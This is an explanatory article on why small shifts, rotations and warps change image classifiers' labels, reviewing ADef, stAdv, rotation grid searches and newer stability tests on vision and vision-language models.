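# Why small geometric changes alter an image classifier's label, and what scene context can add

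## Labels, cues and small changes to an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "golf ball" or "Yorkshire terrier". Modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on example photographs. On standard tests their accuracy is often close to a person's, or better. Yet shifting the picture by a pixel or two, turning it by a few degrees or bending it very slightly may change the label, although a person would see the same object and probably wouldn't notice the difference. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) traces this observation to work that Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard published in 2015.

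Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, show the effect with a 256-by-256-pixel photograph of a golf ball. They cut 32 squares of 224 by 224 pixels from it, sliding the square sideways from one crop to the next, and gave each crop to DINOv2, a large vision model that Meta trained on images without labels. A simple classifier on top of DINOv2 turns its output into a probability for each label. The whole ball is visible in all 32 crops, and crops a few pixels apart are nearly impossible to tell apart by eye, yet the probability for "golf ball" swings up and down as the square slides. The same thing happened with a black widow spider, a water bottle and, when the square slid vertically, a Yorkshire terrier. Shifman and Weiss picked these examples by hand, but they also found that some one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for roughly one test photograph in fifteen.

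Sliding a crop imitates a camera turning by a tiny angle. A thin strip of the scene leaves the frame on one side and a new strip enters on the other. Many earlier tests instead used cyclic shifts, in which the column of pixels that falls off the right edge reappears on the left. Cyclic shifts are convenient for proofs, but cameras don't produce them. Researchers are still studying realistic shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests several newer models on crop shifts and on movements of a sixth of a pixel.

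### From pixels to a label

A colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels reaches the classifier as a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. The network's layers transform these numbers step by step, and the last layer produces one score per label. In the notation of Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, an image x gets the scores F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on up to F_L(x), where L is the number of labels, and the classifier's answer K(x) is the label with the highest score:

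K(x) = argmax F_k(x), over k = 1, …, L.

Programs usually turn scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all labels. Suppose "golf ball" scores 5.0, "ping-pong ball" scores 4.9 and everything else is far behind. The probabilities are then roughly 52% and 48%, and any change to the image that reduces golf ball's lead by more than 0.1 will change the label. If the scores were 5.0 and 1.0, the lead would have to shrink by forty times as much. So a label can change because two scores were nearly tied or because the scores moved a long way, and you can't tell which from the label alone. A probability can also change a lot without changing the top label.

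What counts as a label change depends on the list of labels, which in this field nearly always comes from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the subset that became the standard benchmark, which has 1,000 labels, 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs. The photographs came from Flickr and from search engines, and paid workers checked whether each one contained the labelled object. When the organisers re-examined 1,500 test images by hand, they found only five errors.

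In 2012 the organisers of this collection removed 90 categories to make room for dog breeds, which now account for 120 of the 1,000 labels. A change from one breed of terrier to another therefore counts as a change of label, just as a change from a terrier to a teapot does. The labels also have places in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from the general to the specific, which gives a rough way to measure how unrelated two labels are. Each photograph has a single label, whatever else is in it. In the average category, the labelled object covers about 36% of the picture. The classifier also receives the rest of the picture, much of which is floor, sky, furniture, hands and other objects.

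### What training by example rewards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines supervised learning as training on labelled data to minimise a loss function, which measures how wrong the model is. To train a classifier, the program usually feeds in a labelled photograph, reads the probability p that the model gives the correct label, and computes the penalty −log p. This penalty is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The program then adjusts every weight in the network slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. It repeats this for millions of photographs.

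The penalty depends only on p, not on why p was high. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the consequence in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule. A person would use shape, but the network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers broke the link between object and position.

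A cue is any property of an image that raises or lowers a classifier's score for a label. Dimples are a cue for "golf ball", and short grass may be one too. Some cues are implausible, meaning that they predict the label in the training photographs but no person would accept them as a reason for it. Geirhos's group describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, it could predict the diagnosis fairly well from the hospital.

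Implausible cues can also be invisible. Camera settings and file compression leave faint traces in an image's pixels, and these traces correlate with subject matter. For example, people photograph football with longer lenses than they use for plots of land. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, tested whether networks learn such correlations. They defined 22 settings for JPEG, the common compression format, and assigned one at random to each ImageNet label. They then recompressed the training photographs so that a chosen share of each label's images had its assigned setting. When the share was high, the trained network did worse on ordinary test photographs. As the share rose, it did better on test photographs compressed with their label's assigned setting, so it was evidently using compression to help identify what was in the picture. In ordinary ImageNet, the association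 between label and compression is very weak (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the experiment mostly shows what networks learn to use when the association is stronger. Even so, a network trained on the ordinary photographs encoded more about compression than one trained after the researchers had removed the association.

Scene context means everything in the image except the object to be named: background, setting and other objects. It also supplies cues, which are harder to classify as plausible or implausible. Cows in training photographs mostly stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues cite a classifier that failed on a cow at the beach, and another that labelled a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. People also use the scene, and recognise objects faster in the surroundings where they expect them. But they wouldn't call an animal a cow because it stands on grass, and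 they cope much better than classifiers when the expected surroundings are missing. Grass seems fine as a hint, but it becomes a problem when a classifier relies on it instead of the animal.

The penalty doesn't measure stability under small movements either. Standard ImageNet training uses random crops of each photograph, so the network is trained on the same object in many positions, which puts some indirect pressure on it to give the same answer for all of them. But the program scores each crop separately and never compares the outputs for neighbouring crops.

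### Three kinds of model

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. A filter that responds to a dimple will respond to it wherever it is, so when the picture moves, the map of responses moves with it. This property is called translation equivariance. Pooling steps then merge neighbouring responses, and later layers combine them into larger patterns. This design rules out the position trick in the star-and-moon task. But convolutional networks also change their labels under one-pixel shifts, even though the design should in theory keep the label the same when the image moves slightly. This puzzle concerns how the networks sample the image.

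*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, whose design comes from language models. It cuts the image into a fixed grid of square patches, so a 224-pixel crop with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a marker for its position. Later layers let every patch exchange information with every other, much as a language model relates the words of a sentence. Very little about two-dimensional space is built in, so the model has to learn most of it from data. Trained on ImageNet alone, these models scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks, but with 14 to 300 million training images they matched or beat them. Because the grid is fixed, shifting the image by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. Shifman and Weiss attribute the regular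 rise and fall of probabilities in DINOv2, a vision transformer, to the patches.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace how the design developed in *Frontier Vision-Language Models*. An important forerunner, CLIP, has one network for images and another for captions, trained so that an image and its caption produce similar outputs. It can classify a photograph by checking which label's text fits best. Later systems connected an image network to a large language model through a projector, a small component that converts visual features into the form the language model uses for words. The leading families of 2025 and 2026, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, mostly process images and text in one network from the start. Because a vision-language model answers in free text, there may be no fixed list of labels, and anyone testing one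 for label changes has to decide whether "a golf ball" and "a white ball on grass" are the same answer.

### How small is a small change?

A deformation moves the pixels of an image to slightly different positions without changing their values. A displacement field describes this movement with an arrow for each pixel, showing how far and in which direction it moves. If all the arrows are the same, the image shifts. If they circle around the centre and grow longer towards the edges, it rotates. Other smooth patterns give gentle warps. Most arrows end between pixels, so a program has to blend the neighbouring values, a step called interpolation. Alaifari and colleagues measure the size of a deformation by its longest arrow. The sliding crop fits this description everywhere except at the border, where a new strip of the scene comes in.

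An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model errs, although a person sees the same thing. Engstrom and colleagues require that the classifier's output differ from its output for the original and that the two images be visually similar. A label change by itself need not be intentional, and the original label need not have been correct.

The second condition is the harder one because nobody has a formula for human perception. Researchers have mostly used a pixel norm instead, which measures how much the pixel values of two images differ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists the three common choices: the number of pixels that changed, the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) and the largest single difference. It adds that none matches human judgement perfectly.

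For geometric changes the mismatch is extreme. If a picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted one pixel to the right, every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel becomes black. All three norms of the difference are as large as possible, the same as for a photographic negative, but the viewer sees the same stripes. Photographs are smoother, but they have edges, and moving an edge by one pixel produces large differences in pixel value. Alaifari's group computed deformations that changed the labels of two ImageNet classifiers. The largest displacement in each deformation averaged less than 0.6 of a pixel. The largest difference in pixel value averaged about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 25 times the limit of 2/255 that was common in work on ImageNet at the time. In the examples the group shows, the altered photographs aren't visibly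 different from the originals.

Engstrom's group say that two images look alike if the norm of the change between them is small enough. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) argues instead that a change with a small norm can greatly alter what a person sees, and that two images from different categories can lie very close together. Both can be right, because the guarantee depends mostly on how small the norm is. A limit of 2/255 is far stricter than the 0.1 to 0.3 that researchers have allowed for handwritten digits. The length of the longest arrow is also an imperfect measure. One-pixel arrows in random directions would scramble fine detail, but they are harmless if they all point the same way, so smoothness matters as well as length.

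The golf ball example raises three questions. First, why does the label change when the image barely does, and is the new label unrelated to the old one, as people often assume, or closely related? Second, what does the change show about the cues behind the original label, given that the dimples and round outline are still there after a one-pixel shift? Third, could the scene make the label more stable, since the fairway around the ball looks much the same in every crop? This last possibility assumes that classifiers make too little use of context, which the cow on the beach already gives us reason to doubt.

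## How a deformation that changes the label is found

Sliding a crop across a photograph gives only a few dozen versions of the picture, so a program can try them all. A general deformation is much harder to search for because each pixel can move by a different amount horizontally and vertically. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 50,176 pixels, which makes about 100,000 numbers to choose. Two methods from 2018, ADef and stAdv, calculate these numbers from the network's weights. A simpler approach allows only rotations and shifts, which take three numbers, and tries several hundred combinations.

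### The deformed image

Write x(u) for the colour of image x at position u, and t(u) for the arrow at that position. Alaifari and colleagues define the deformed image as

x_t(u) = x(u + t(u)).

The arrow at u points to the place in the original image where the new image gets its colour at u. If every arrow is one pixel long and points right, each position takes the colour of its right-hand neighbour, and the picture moves one pixel to the left. The arrows point back to the original image so that every position in the new image gets exactly one colour. Arrows pointing from the original image to the new one could leave some positions with no colour and give others several.

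The size of the deformation is the length of its longest arrow:

‖t‖ = max over u of √(t₁(u)² + t₂(u)²),

where t₁ and t₂ are the horizontal and vertical parts, in pixels. This measures the arrows and not the visible change. In a patch of even blue sky, fairly long arrows may alter nothing, because they fetch the same blue from somewhere else in the patch. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, use a different measure, based on how quickly the arrows change from one place to the next. On that measure a uniform shift has size zero, however far it moves the picture.

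When an arrow ends between pixels, the usual method, bilinear interpolation, averages the four surrounding pixels, giving more weight to the closer ones. Suppose an arrow ends a quarter of the way from a pixel of brightness 0.8 to its right-hand neighbour of brightness 0.4. The new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, which neither pixel had. Moving something by a fraction of a pixel on a real grid therefore always involves some blending, so a deformation moves pixels without changing their values only in an idealised sense. This blending matters for very small deformations.

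### ADef: closing the gap between two scores

ADef starts with an image correctly classified as l and picks another label k. The score gap f(x) = F_k(x) − F_l(x) is negative while l scores higher than k, and the label changes once the gap rises above zero.

There is no practical way to solve for the arrows exactly, because the network between the pixels and the scores is too complicated. But when the arrows are short, a straight-line approximation is fairly accurate:

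f(x_t) ≈ f(x) + Σ d(u) · t(u),

where the sum runs over all pixels. The sensitivity d(u) is the amount by which the gap rises per pixel of movement at u. It is the product of two slopes: how fast the gap responds to the brightness at u, and how fast brightness changes across the image at u. The first comes from the network's weights, by the same calculation that training uses. The second comes from comparing neighbouring pixels.

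ADef needs arrows that bring the right-hand side to zero. Many fields do, and ADef takes the one with the smallest sum of squared arrow lengths:

t(u) = −f(x) · d(u) / Σ |d(v)|², where the sum runs over all pixels v.

For example, suppose three pixels in a row have sensitivities of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5 per pixel of movement, and the gap is −0.6. The squared sensitivities add up to 0.25 + 1.00 + 0.25 = 1.5, and 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4, so each pixel's arrow is 0.4 times its sensitivity. The resulting field is (0.2, 0.4, 0.2). Its predicted effect is 0.5 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, which closes the gap. The middle pixel moves furthest because its sensitivity is highest.

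Moving all three pixels by 0.3 would also close the gap, since 0.3 × (0.5 + 1.0 + 0.5) = 0.6. This field has a larger sum of squares (0.27 instead of 0.24), but its longest arrow is shorter (0.3 instead of 0.4). ADef minimises the sum of squares, while Alaifari's group report the length of the longest arrow. By that reported measure, the smallest deformation that changes a label may be smaller than the one ADef finds.

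Raw sensitivities can differ sharply between neighbouring pixels, and following them exactly could scramble fine detail. ADef therefore smooths the field by replacing each arrow with a weighted average of the arrows around it, then rescales the result so that the predicted gap is still zero. It applies the deformation and runs the network on the new image. The prediction relies on a straight-line approximation, so the old label often still scores highest. If it does, ADef recalculates the sensitivities and repeats the process. On ImageNet this took about four rounds on average. If the search ends in an exact tie, ADef lengthens every arrow by 10% to change the label.

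Alaifari and colleagues tested ADef on two convolutional networks from the mid-2010s, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101, using ImageNet validation photographs that the networks classified correctly. They used the network's second choice as the rival label, which partly determines which labels the search reaches. They counted a success if the label changed and no arrow was longer than three pixels. ADef succeeded on 98.9% of the images for Inception-v3 and 99.8% for ResNet-101, and the longest arrow in each deformation averaged about 0.6 pixels.

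The success rate falls when the field has to be smoother. For Inception-v3 it was 99.1% with no smoothing, 95.9% with a smoothing filter whose standard deviation was two pixels, 86.7% at four pixels, and 67.5% at eight. Part of this decline comes from the three-pixel limit, which the group warn may be too strict for smooth fields, since these can exceed it and still be hard to see. But the longest arrow in the successful deformations also grew, from 0.53 to 1.17 pixels, so smoother deformations do have to be larger. The network is most vulnerable to fine, local movements, which cameras and real objects seldom produce.

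Handwritten digits needed larger deformations than photographs. On MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel digits, ADef still succeeded more than 99% of the time, but the longest arrow averaged 1.1 to 1.2 pixels. That is about 4% of the image's width, compared with roughly 0.2% for the photographs. A person might notice some of the changes. In one case, the top of a 4 curved so much that the digit looked more like a 9, so the network's mistake was at least partly understandable.

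### stAdv: trading the label against smoothness

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, build smoothness into the goal from the start. Their method, stAdv, is targeted: the researcher chooses the wrong label in advance. It then looks for the field t that minimises

L_adv(t) + 0.05 × L_flow(t).

The first term measures how far the target label's score is below the highest score of any other label. If the target scores 3 and the best other label scores 5, the term equals 2, and it is zero once the target has the highest score. The second term adds up the lengths of the differences between the arrows of every pair of neighbouring pixels. Two neighbours that both move 0.3 of a pixel to the right add nothing, while two that move 0.3 of a pixel in opposite directions, one right and one left, add 0.6.

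A standard optimisation program adjusts all the arrows together, over many steps, to reduce the total. At first, bending the image lowers the label term. Once the target label is ahead, only the smoothness term is left, and the program can lower it only as far as it can while keeping the target ahead. ADef instead stops as soon as the label changes. Unlike ADef, stAdv has no limit on arrow length. It penalises only relative movement, so shifting the whole picture would add no penalty. This fits human perception fairly well, since people hardly notice a uniform shift but easily see a bent straight line.

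On MNIST, stAdv succeeded on at least 99.95% of digits against each of three networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, it succeeded 99.6% and 98.8% of the time against two networks. Xiao and colleagues give examples for ImageNet-sized photographs but no success rate. In one example, three slightly different fields change the label from "mountain bike" to "goldfish", "Maltese dog" and "tabby cat" respectively. Nearly 90% of the movement falls on the bike, although the picture contains other objects. The arrows tend to be longest near edges.

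Xiao's group also checked whether people could see the changes. They made 600 deformed photographs, showed each one next to its original for two seconds, and asked which looked more realistic. The 93 participants made 2,740 judgements and picked the deformed version 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. This is better evidence of invisibility than any norm, although someone who could study the pair for a minute might do better. Participants weren't asked to name the object, but with changes this faint they would almost certainly have given both versions the same name.

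### Rotations and shifts by trial

ADef and stAdv both need the network's weights. Engstrom and colleagues wanted to know what someone could do with much less: no weights, and only rotations and shifts. They turn the image by an angle θ around its centre and then move it by (a, b) pixels, so a point at (u, v) goes to

(u cos θ − v sin θ + a, u sin θ + v cos θ + b).

The ImageNet test allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 24 pixels in each direction. It combined 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, giving 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings per photograph. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly at all 775 settings, so the result is a worst-case accuracy for this grid. The network was ResNet-50, a convolutional network from the same family as ResNet-101.

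| Changes allowed | Search | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 76.0% |
| Rotation and shift | One random setting | 63.4% |
| Rotation and shift | 200 gradient steps | 63.1% |
| Rotation and shift | Worst of 10 random settings | 47.8% |
| Rotation and shift | Full grid | 31.4% |
| Shift only | Grid | 60.4% |
| Rotation only | Grid | 45.0% |

The gradient search did surprisingly badly. At each step, it calculated how a small change in angle or shift would affect the loss, then moved in the direction that increased it. After 200 steps, it had lowered accuracy about as much as trying a single random setting, and far less than trying ten.

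A gradient search can miss a rotation or shift that changes the label, because it climbs the nearest peak in the loss and stays there, even if that peak is too low. Engstrom's group plotted the loss against angle and shift for individual images and found many separate peaks, most of them low. The angles that fooled the network on a given photograph didn't form one continuous range. A network might be wrong at 8 degrees, right at 12 and wrong again at 20. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction to follow.

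The same kind of calculation works very well for ADef, probably mainly because ADef has many more numbers to adjust. With 100,000 or more, some combination of small movements will nearly always increase the loss a little further, whereas a search over only three numbers gets stuck when it reaches a low peak. Engstrom and colleagues also suspect that the uneven loss landscape is such an obstacle because there are so few parameters. However, three parameters are few enough for a program to try a grid of settings.

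Cropping doesn't explain the errors. Shifting or turning a picture pushes part of it out of the frame and leaves black areas at the edges, so the network might have lost part of the object. Engstrom's group repeated the test with photographs placed on a larger black canvas, where nothing could leave the frame, and a network trained on such images. Accuracy fell from 73.6% to 15.4%, a bigger drop than in the original test. How the empty areas are filled does affect accuracy. Networks trained with black filling did much worse when the test used mirrored edges, and vice versa.

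These changes are easy to see. A 30-degree rotation moves the middle of each side of a 299-pixel image by about 77 pixels, and anyone would notice the tilt, though they would still recognise what is in the picture. A rotation whose longest arrow was 0.6 of a pixel, like ADef's average, would turn the image by only about a sixth of a degree. The grid search therefore shows that ResNet-50 often fails on views that people handle easily, while ADef shows that it can fail on images people can't tell apart. ADef left almost no images correctly classified, while the grid search left 31% despite using much longer arrows, so being able to move each pixel separately evidently helps a search more than being able to move pixels a long way.

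### Where deformations and pixel changes overlap

When arrows are short, a deformation is nearly the same thing as a particular change in pixel values. Along a row of pixels,

x(u + t) ≈ x(u) + t × (slope of the brightness at u).

The new image is the old one plus a correction, which at each pixel is the arrow times the local slope in brightness. *Built-in Elastic Transformations for Improved Robustness* (2021) writes the correction for a small transformation as εLf, where ε is the transformation's size, f is the list of original pixel values, and L is a matrix that depends on the type of transformation. In flat areas the slope is zero, so nothing changes. At an edge where brightness rises by 0.4 per pixel, an arrow of half a pixel changes the value by 0.2. A sub-pixel deformation is therefore, to a first approximation, a pixel change confined to edges and texture, which is why ADef's and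 stAdv's arrows gather at edges.

So any sub-pixel deformation is also a possible pixel attack if the limit on pixel changes is loose enough, but it usually isn't. Under the 2/255 limit for ImageNet, the arrow at that same edge could be at most a fiftieth of a pixel long. A pixel attack, however, can add faint noise to a clear sky, where a deformation changes nothing. Geometric and pixel attacks are thus similar in kind at small scales, but the limits researchers set on them allow very different sets of images.

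The straight-line formula also leaves something out. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, point out that bilinear interpolation has a kink at every pixel, because the slope to the left of a pixel usually differs from the slope to the right. For a movement t of less than one pixel along a row, the exact change at pixel p is

t × [x(p+1) − x(p−1)] / 2 + |t| × [x(p+1) − 2x(p) + x(p−1)] / 2.

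Suppose a thin bright line has brightness 0.8, with 0.2 on either side. The first term is zero because the two neighbours are equal, so the ordinary formula gives no change. The second term is |t| × (−0.6), so moving the line a tenth of a pixel in either direction dims its centre by 0.06. This dimming is a slight blur, and it contributes as much to the effect as the movement does.

The absolute value also means that effects don't simply add up. At a given pixel, a small rotation might pull to the left while a small shift pulls to the right. Together they leave the pixel almost where it was and cause little blur, but adding their separately measured effects would count the blur from both. Bounja and Sakat tested how much this matters by predicting whether ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network newer than ResNet, would change its label for 16,384 transformed versions of 256 photographs. Adding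 up separate effects gave the wrong prediction 11.97% of the time, and the corrected formula 10.23%. Running the network on slightly transformed copies and extrapolating lowered the error to 10.00% but took more computing. The correction made a small improvement, but roughly one prediction in ten was wrong with every method, presumably because the network's response isn't linear.

Petrini's group found that, for deformations much smaller than a pixel, their measurements depended heavily on the interpolation method. This dependence disappeared only when the typical movement reached about one pixel. ADef's deformations on ImageNet are mostly below that size, so some of its success may depend on the blending that bilinear interpolation introduces. A different interpolation method might give somewhat different numbers.

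Trained networks, however, are less sensitive to smooth deformations than to noise. Petrini and colleagues generated random smooth deformations, with movements of about one pixel, and compared them with random noise that changed the pixel values by the same total amount. They divided the squared change in the network's output under deformation by the squared change under noise. Before training, this ratio was about 1. After training, it was between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern convolutional networks, so a deformation moved the output roughly three to ten times less than equally large noise. Across 15 network designs on CIFAR-10, those with lower ratios also made fewer errors. Training therefore makes most smooth deformations harmless, but ADef and stAdv search for the exceptions. A space with 100,000 dimensions can contain many exceptions that random sampling would almost never find.

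Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, use geometric changes to build better pixel attacks. They want pixel changes calculated on one network to also fool another whose weights they don't have. At each step they warp the image in several ways, as if the camera had moved, and look for a pixel change that works on all the warped copies. When the changes were calculated on ResNet-50 and tested on ConViT, a vision transformer, these warps raised the success rate from 13.7% to 49.3%. Irregular elastic warps raised it only to 23.0%. The final image contains pixel changes but no deformation.

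### Does resistance to pixel changes help?

If small deformations are a kind of pixel change, a network that resists pixel changes should also resist small deformations. Researchers can make a network more resistant to pixel changes by searching for the most damaging changes within some limit and training the network on images altered that way.

Alaifari and colleagues found that adversarial training cut ADef's success rate on two networks that classify digits from over 99% to 6.7% and 20.3%. Xiao and colleagues found that it helped less against stAdv, which still succeeded 28% to 50% of the time on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The pixel attacks they tried on these networks succeeded less than 23% of the time.

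Engstrom and colleagues found that making a network resistant to pixel changes gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. Their grid search allowed shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Under this search, an ordinary MNIST network kept 26.0% accuracy and the pixel-resistant one only 1.2%. With shifts alone, they kept 89.8% and 34.1%, so resistance to pixel changes had apparently made the network much worse at handling shifted digits. On CIFAR-10, the two networks had similar accuracy under the full search, at 2.8% and 6.0%. When pixel changes were combined with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up, as one would expect if the network has two mostly separate weaknesses.

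Most of the disagreement probably comes from the size of the deformations. ADef's small displacements exploit the network's sensitivity to brightness, which pixel training reduces. A three-pixel shift, however, can move a whole pen stroke onto blank paper, changing some pixels by nearly the full range from 0 to 1. Training with the usual MNIST limit of 0.3 doesn't prepare a network for changes that large.

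ADef may also have failed on the pixel-resistant networks because its search got stuck. Engstrom's gradient search left a pixel-resistant MNIST network with 81.2% accuracy, which made it look fairly robust, but the grid search reduced its accuracy to 1.2%. ADef also relies on gradients, so its low success rate is only weak evidence that few harmful deformations exist. A high success rate is much more informative, because every success is an actual image with a changed label.

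*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, for a simple invented task with two labels, resistance to small pixel changes and resistance to rotations and shifts are nearly mutually exclusive. One pixel carries a strong signal, and a model that relies on it can withstand small changes in value. But a small rotation or shift can move that pixel to any of a number of positions, which hides it among the others. Shifts of up to three pixels each way, for example, give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. The proof explains how a conflict could arise, but it assumes that the strong signal is a single pixel whose usefulness depends on the model knowing where it is. Convolutional networks detect the same patterns at every position, so it's unclear how much of the conflict applies to them. The MNIST results also suggest a conflict, but the CIFAR-10 results don't.

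### Tests on newer models

The success rates of ADef, stAdv and the rotation grid come from tests on networks that are now about a decade old. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 cover newer kinds of model, but they use larger changes or different tasks, so they don't show whether ADef would still reach 99%.

*When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which imitates creased paper or cloth, comes closest to the older experiments. Its program generates an imaginary surface with ripples of three sizes spreading out from random centres. The steeper the surface is at a point, the longer the arrow there. The program also adjusts brightness, as folds would. To find a harmful crease, it uses a genetic algorithm, which tries several sets of settings, keeps the best, mixes and randomly alters them, and repeats. The search takes up to 350 attempts per image and needs the model's output probabilities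 but not its weights.

The test targeted four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using 300 everyday photographs in 30 categories. Accuracy fell from 98% to 66% for the most resistant version and from 97% to 43% for the least resistant. The creased images also caused errors in larger systems that the search had never used. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, answered 45% of questions correctly, down from 68%.

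But these changes are visible. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how natural the images looked. The originals averaged 3.65, and the most damaging versions scored between 2.3 and 2.7. The changes also alter brightness as well as geometry. Hu and colleagues call the brightness change mild, yet their settings let the darkest parts of a fold drop to between 40% and 80% of their original brightness. The accuracy figures combine the two effects, so some of the damage may have come from the shading. The experiment does show that newer training methods and much larger datasets haven't removed the problem for visible, cloth-like distortions.

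Vision-language models also change their answers under much simpler movements. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested models' answers to questions about photographs under a short list of changes to each photograph, which amounts to a very small grid search. With eight sideways shifts of at most 16 pixels, GPT-4o changed its answer at least once for 19% of the images, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 17%. With two rotations, of 30 degrees to either side, GPT-4o did so for 15% and Gemini for 16%. In one case, a two-pixel shift changed the answer of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL, from "yes" to "no" on whether the picture contained two monarch butterflies.

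Some of these changes are legitimate, since the right answer to whether a squirrel is climbing up may depend on how the picture is rotated. The shifts were also cyclic, which no camera produces. A changed answer isn't always a new mistake, because the first answer may have been wrong. Still, 19% from eight settings is a lot, and a finer grid could only find more.

Newer models differ widely in how well they recognise large rotations of photographs, even when asked directly. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the true pairs when the images were photographs turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. It recognised 85% for sketches and 70% for handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, even though the characters were turned by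 at most 90 degrees. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 85% on photographs to 55% on the characters. Two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model with public weights, recognised only 29% and 0.5% of the rotated photographs. Qiu's group conclude that even the strong models rely largely on recognising what is in a picture, and have trouble comparing bare shapes. This test is much easier than an attack such as ADef, because the model is told that a rotation may have taken place, so ADef could still often succeed against a model that scores 99% here.

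## How often a small change alters the answer without any search

ADef and stAdv calculate a separate deformation for every image, and the rotation test picks the worst of 775 settings. Camera shake involves no such search, so to learn how often labels change in ordinary use, researchers apply a small change without tailoring it to the image and count how many labels change.

### Two ways of counting

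K(x) is again the classifier's answer to image x. Write x_s for the same image after a change s, such as a shift of one pixel to the left. Let [K(x_s) = K(x)] equal 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Shifman and Weiss use two measures, the second of which they call adversarial robustness:

consistency = average of [K(x_s) = K(x)] over all images x and all allowed changes s

worst-case robustness = average over all images x of the smallest value of [K(x_s) = K(x)] among the allowed changes s.

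Consistency is the probability that the answer stays the same after a randomly chosen change. Worst-case robustness is the share of images whose answer stays the same under every allowed change.

Suppose there are 100 photographs and eight allowed shifts, one pixel in each direction including the diagonals. Ninety photographs keep their label under all eight shifts, and each of the other ten loses it under two. Of the 800 shifted photographs, 20 have a new label, so consistency is 97.5%. Worst-case robustness is only 90%, because ten photographs have at least one shift that changes the label. Consistency is the relevant measure for a single snapshot, while worst-case robustness matters if someone can choose the shift and, to some extent, for video, since a moving camera films the same thing from many positions.

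Worst-case robustness can't be higher than consistency over the same changes. Testing more changes can lower worst-case robustness but never raise it, because each one is another chance to fail, so a worst-case figure means little without the list of changes tested. Unlike worst-case accuracy in the rotation test, neither measure depends on whether the answer is right, so a classifier that called every picture a golf ball would score 100% on both.

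### One-pixel shifts

The first systematic count came from Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* They took 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set and made two versions of each, one pixel apart. They did this in four ways:

- Cut a random square out of the photograph, resize it to 224 by 224 pixels, then repeat with the square moved diagonally by one pixel.
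- Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it on a black 224-pixel canvas, and move it by one pixel.
- Do the same, but fill the canvas with colours blended from the nearby parts of the photograph.
- Leave the small photograph where it is on the black canvas and enlarge it by one pixel.

The top label changed almost 30% of the time in the worst combinations of network and method. This often-quoted figure comes from the canvas methods. For five convolutional networks, moving the photograph on a black canvas changed 11% to 29% of labels, while moving the crop changed 5% to 14%. Training details also seem to matter, since two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries had rates of 29% and 20% on the canvas, and 14% and 6% with crops.

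For ordinary photographs, the crop results are a better guide than the canvas results, for two reasons. The networks had been trained on ordinary crops and had seen few small photographs in large black frames. One pixel is also 1% of the width of a 100-pixel picture but less than half a percent of a 224-pixel one. Azulay and Weiss acknowledge the first point, but reply that a fully translation-invariant system would give the same answer to any picture and its shifted copy, while a partially invariant one does so only for pictures that resemble its training data. The canvas results therefore still show that these networks aren't fully invariant.

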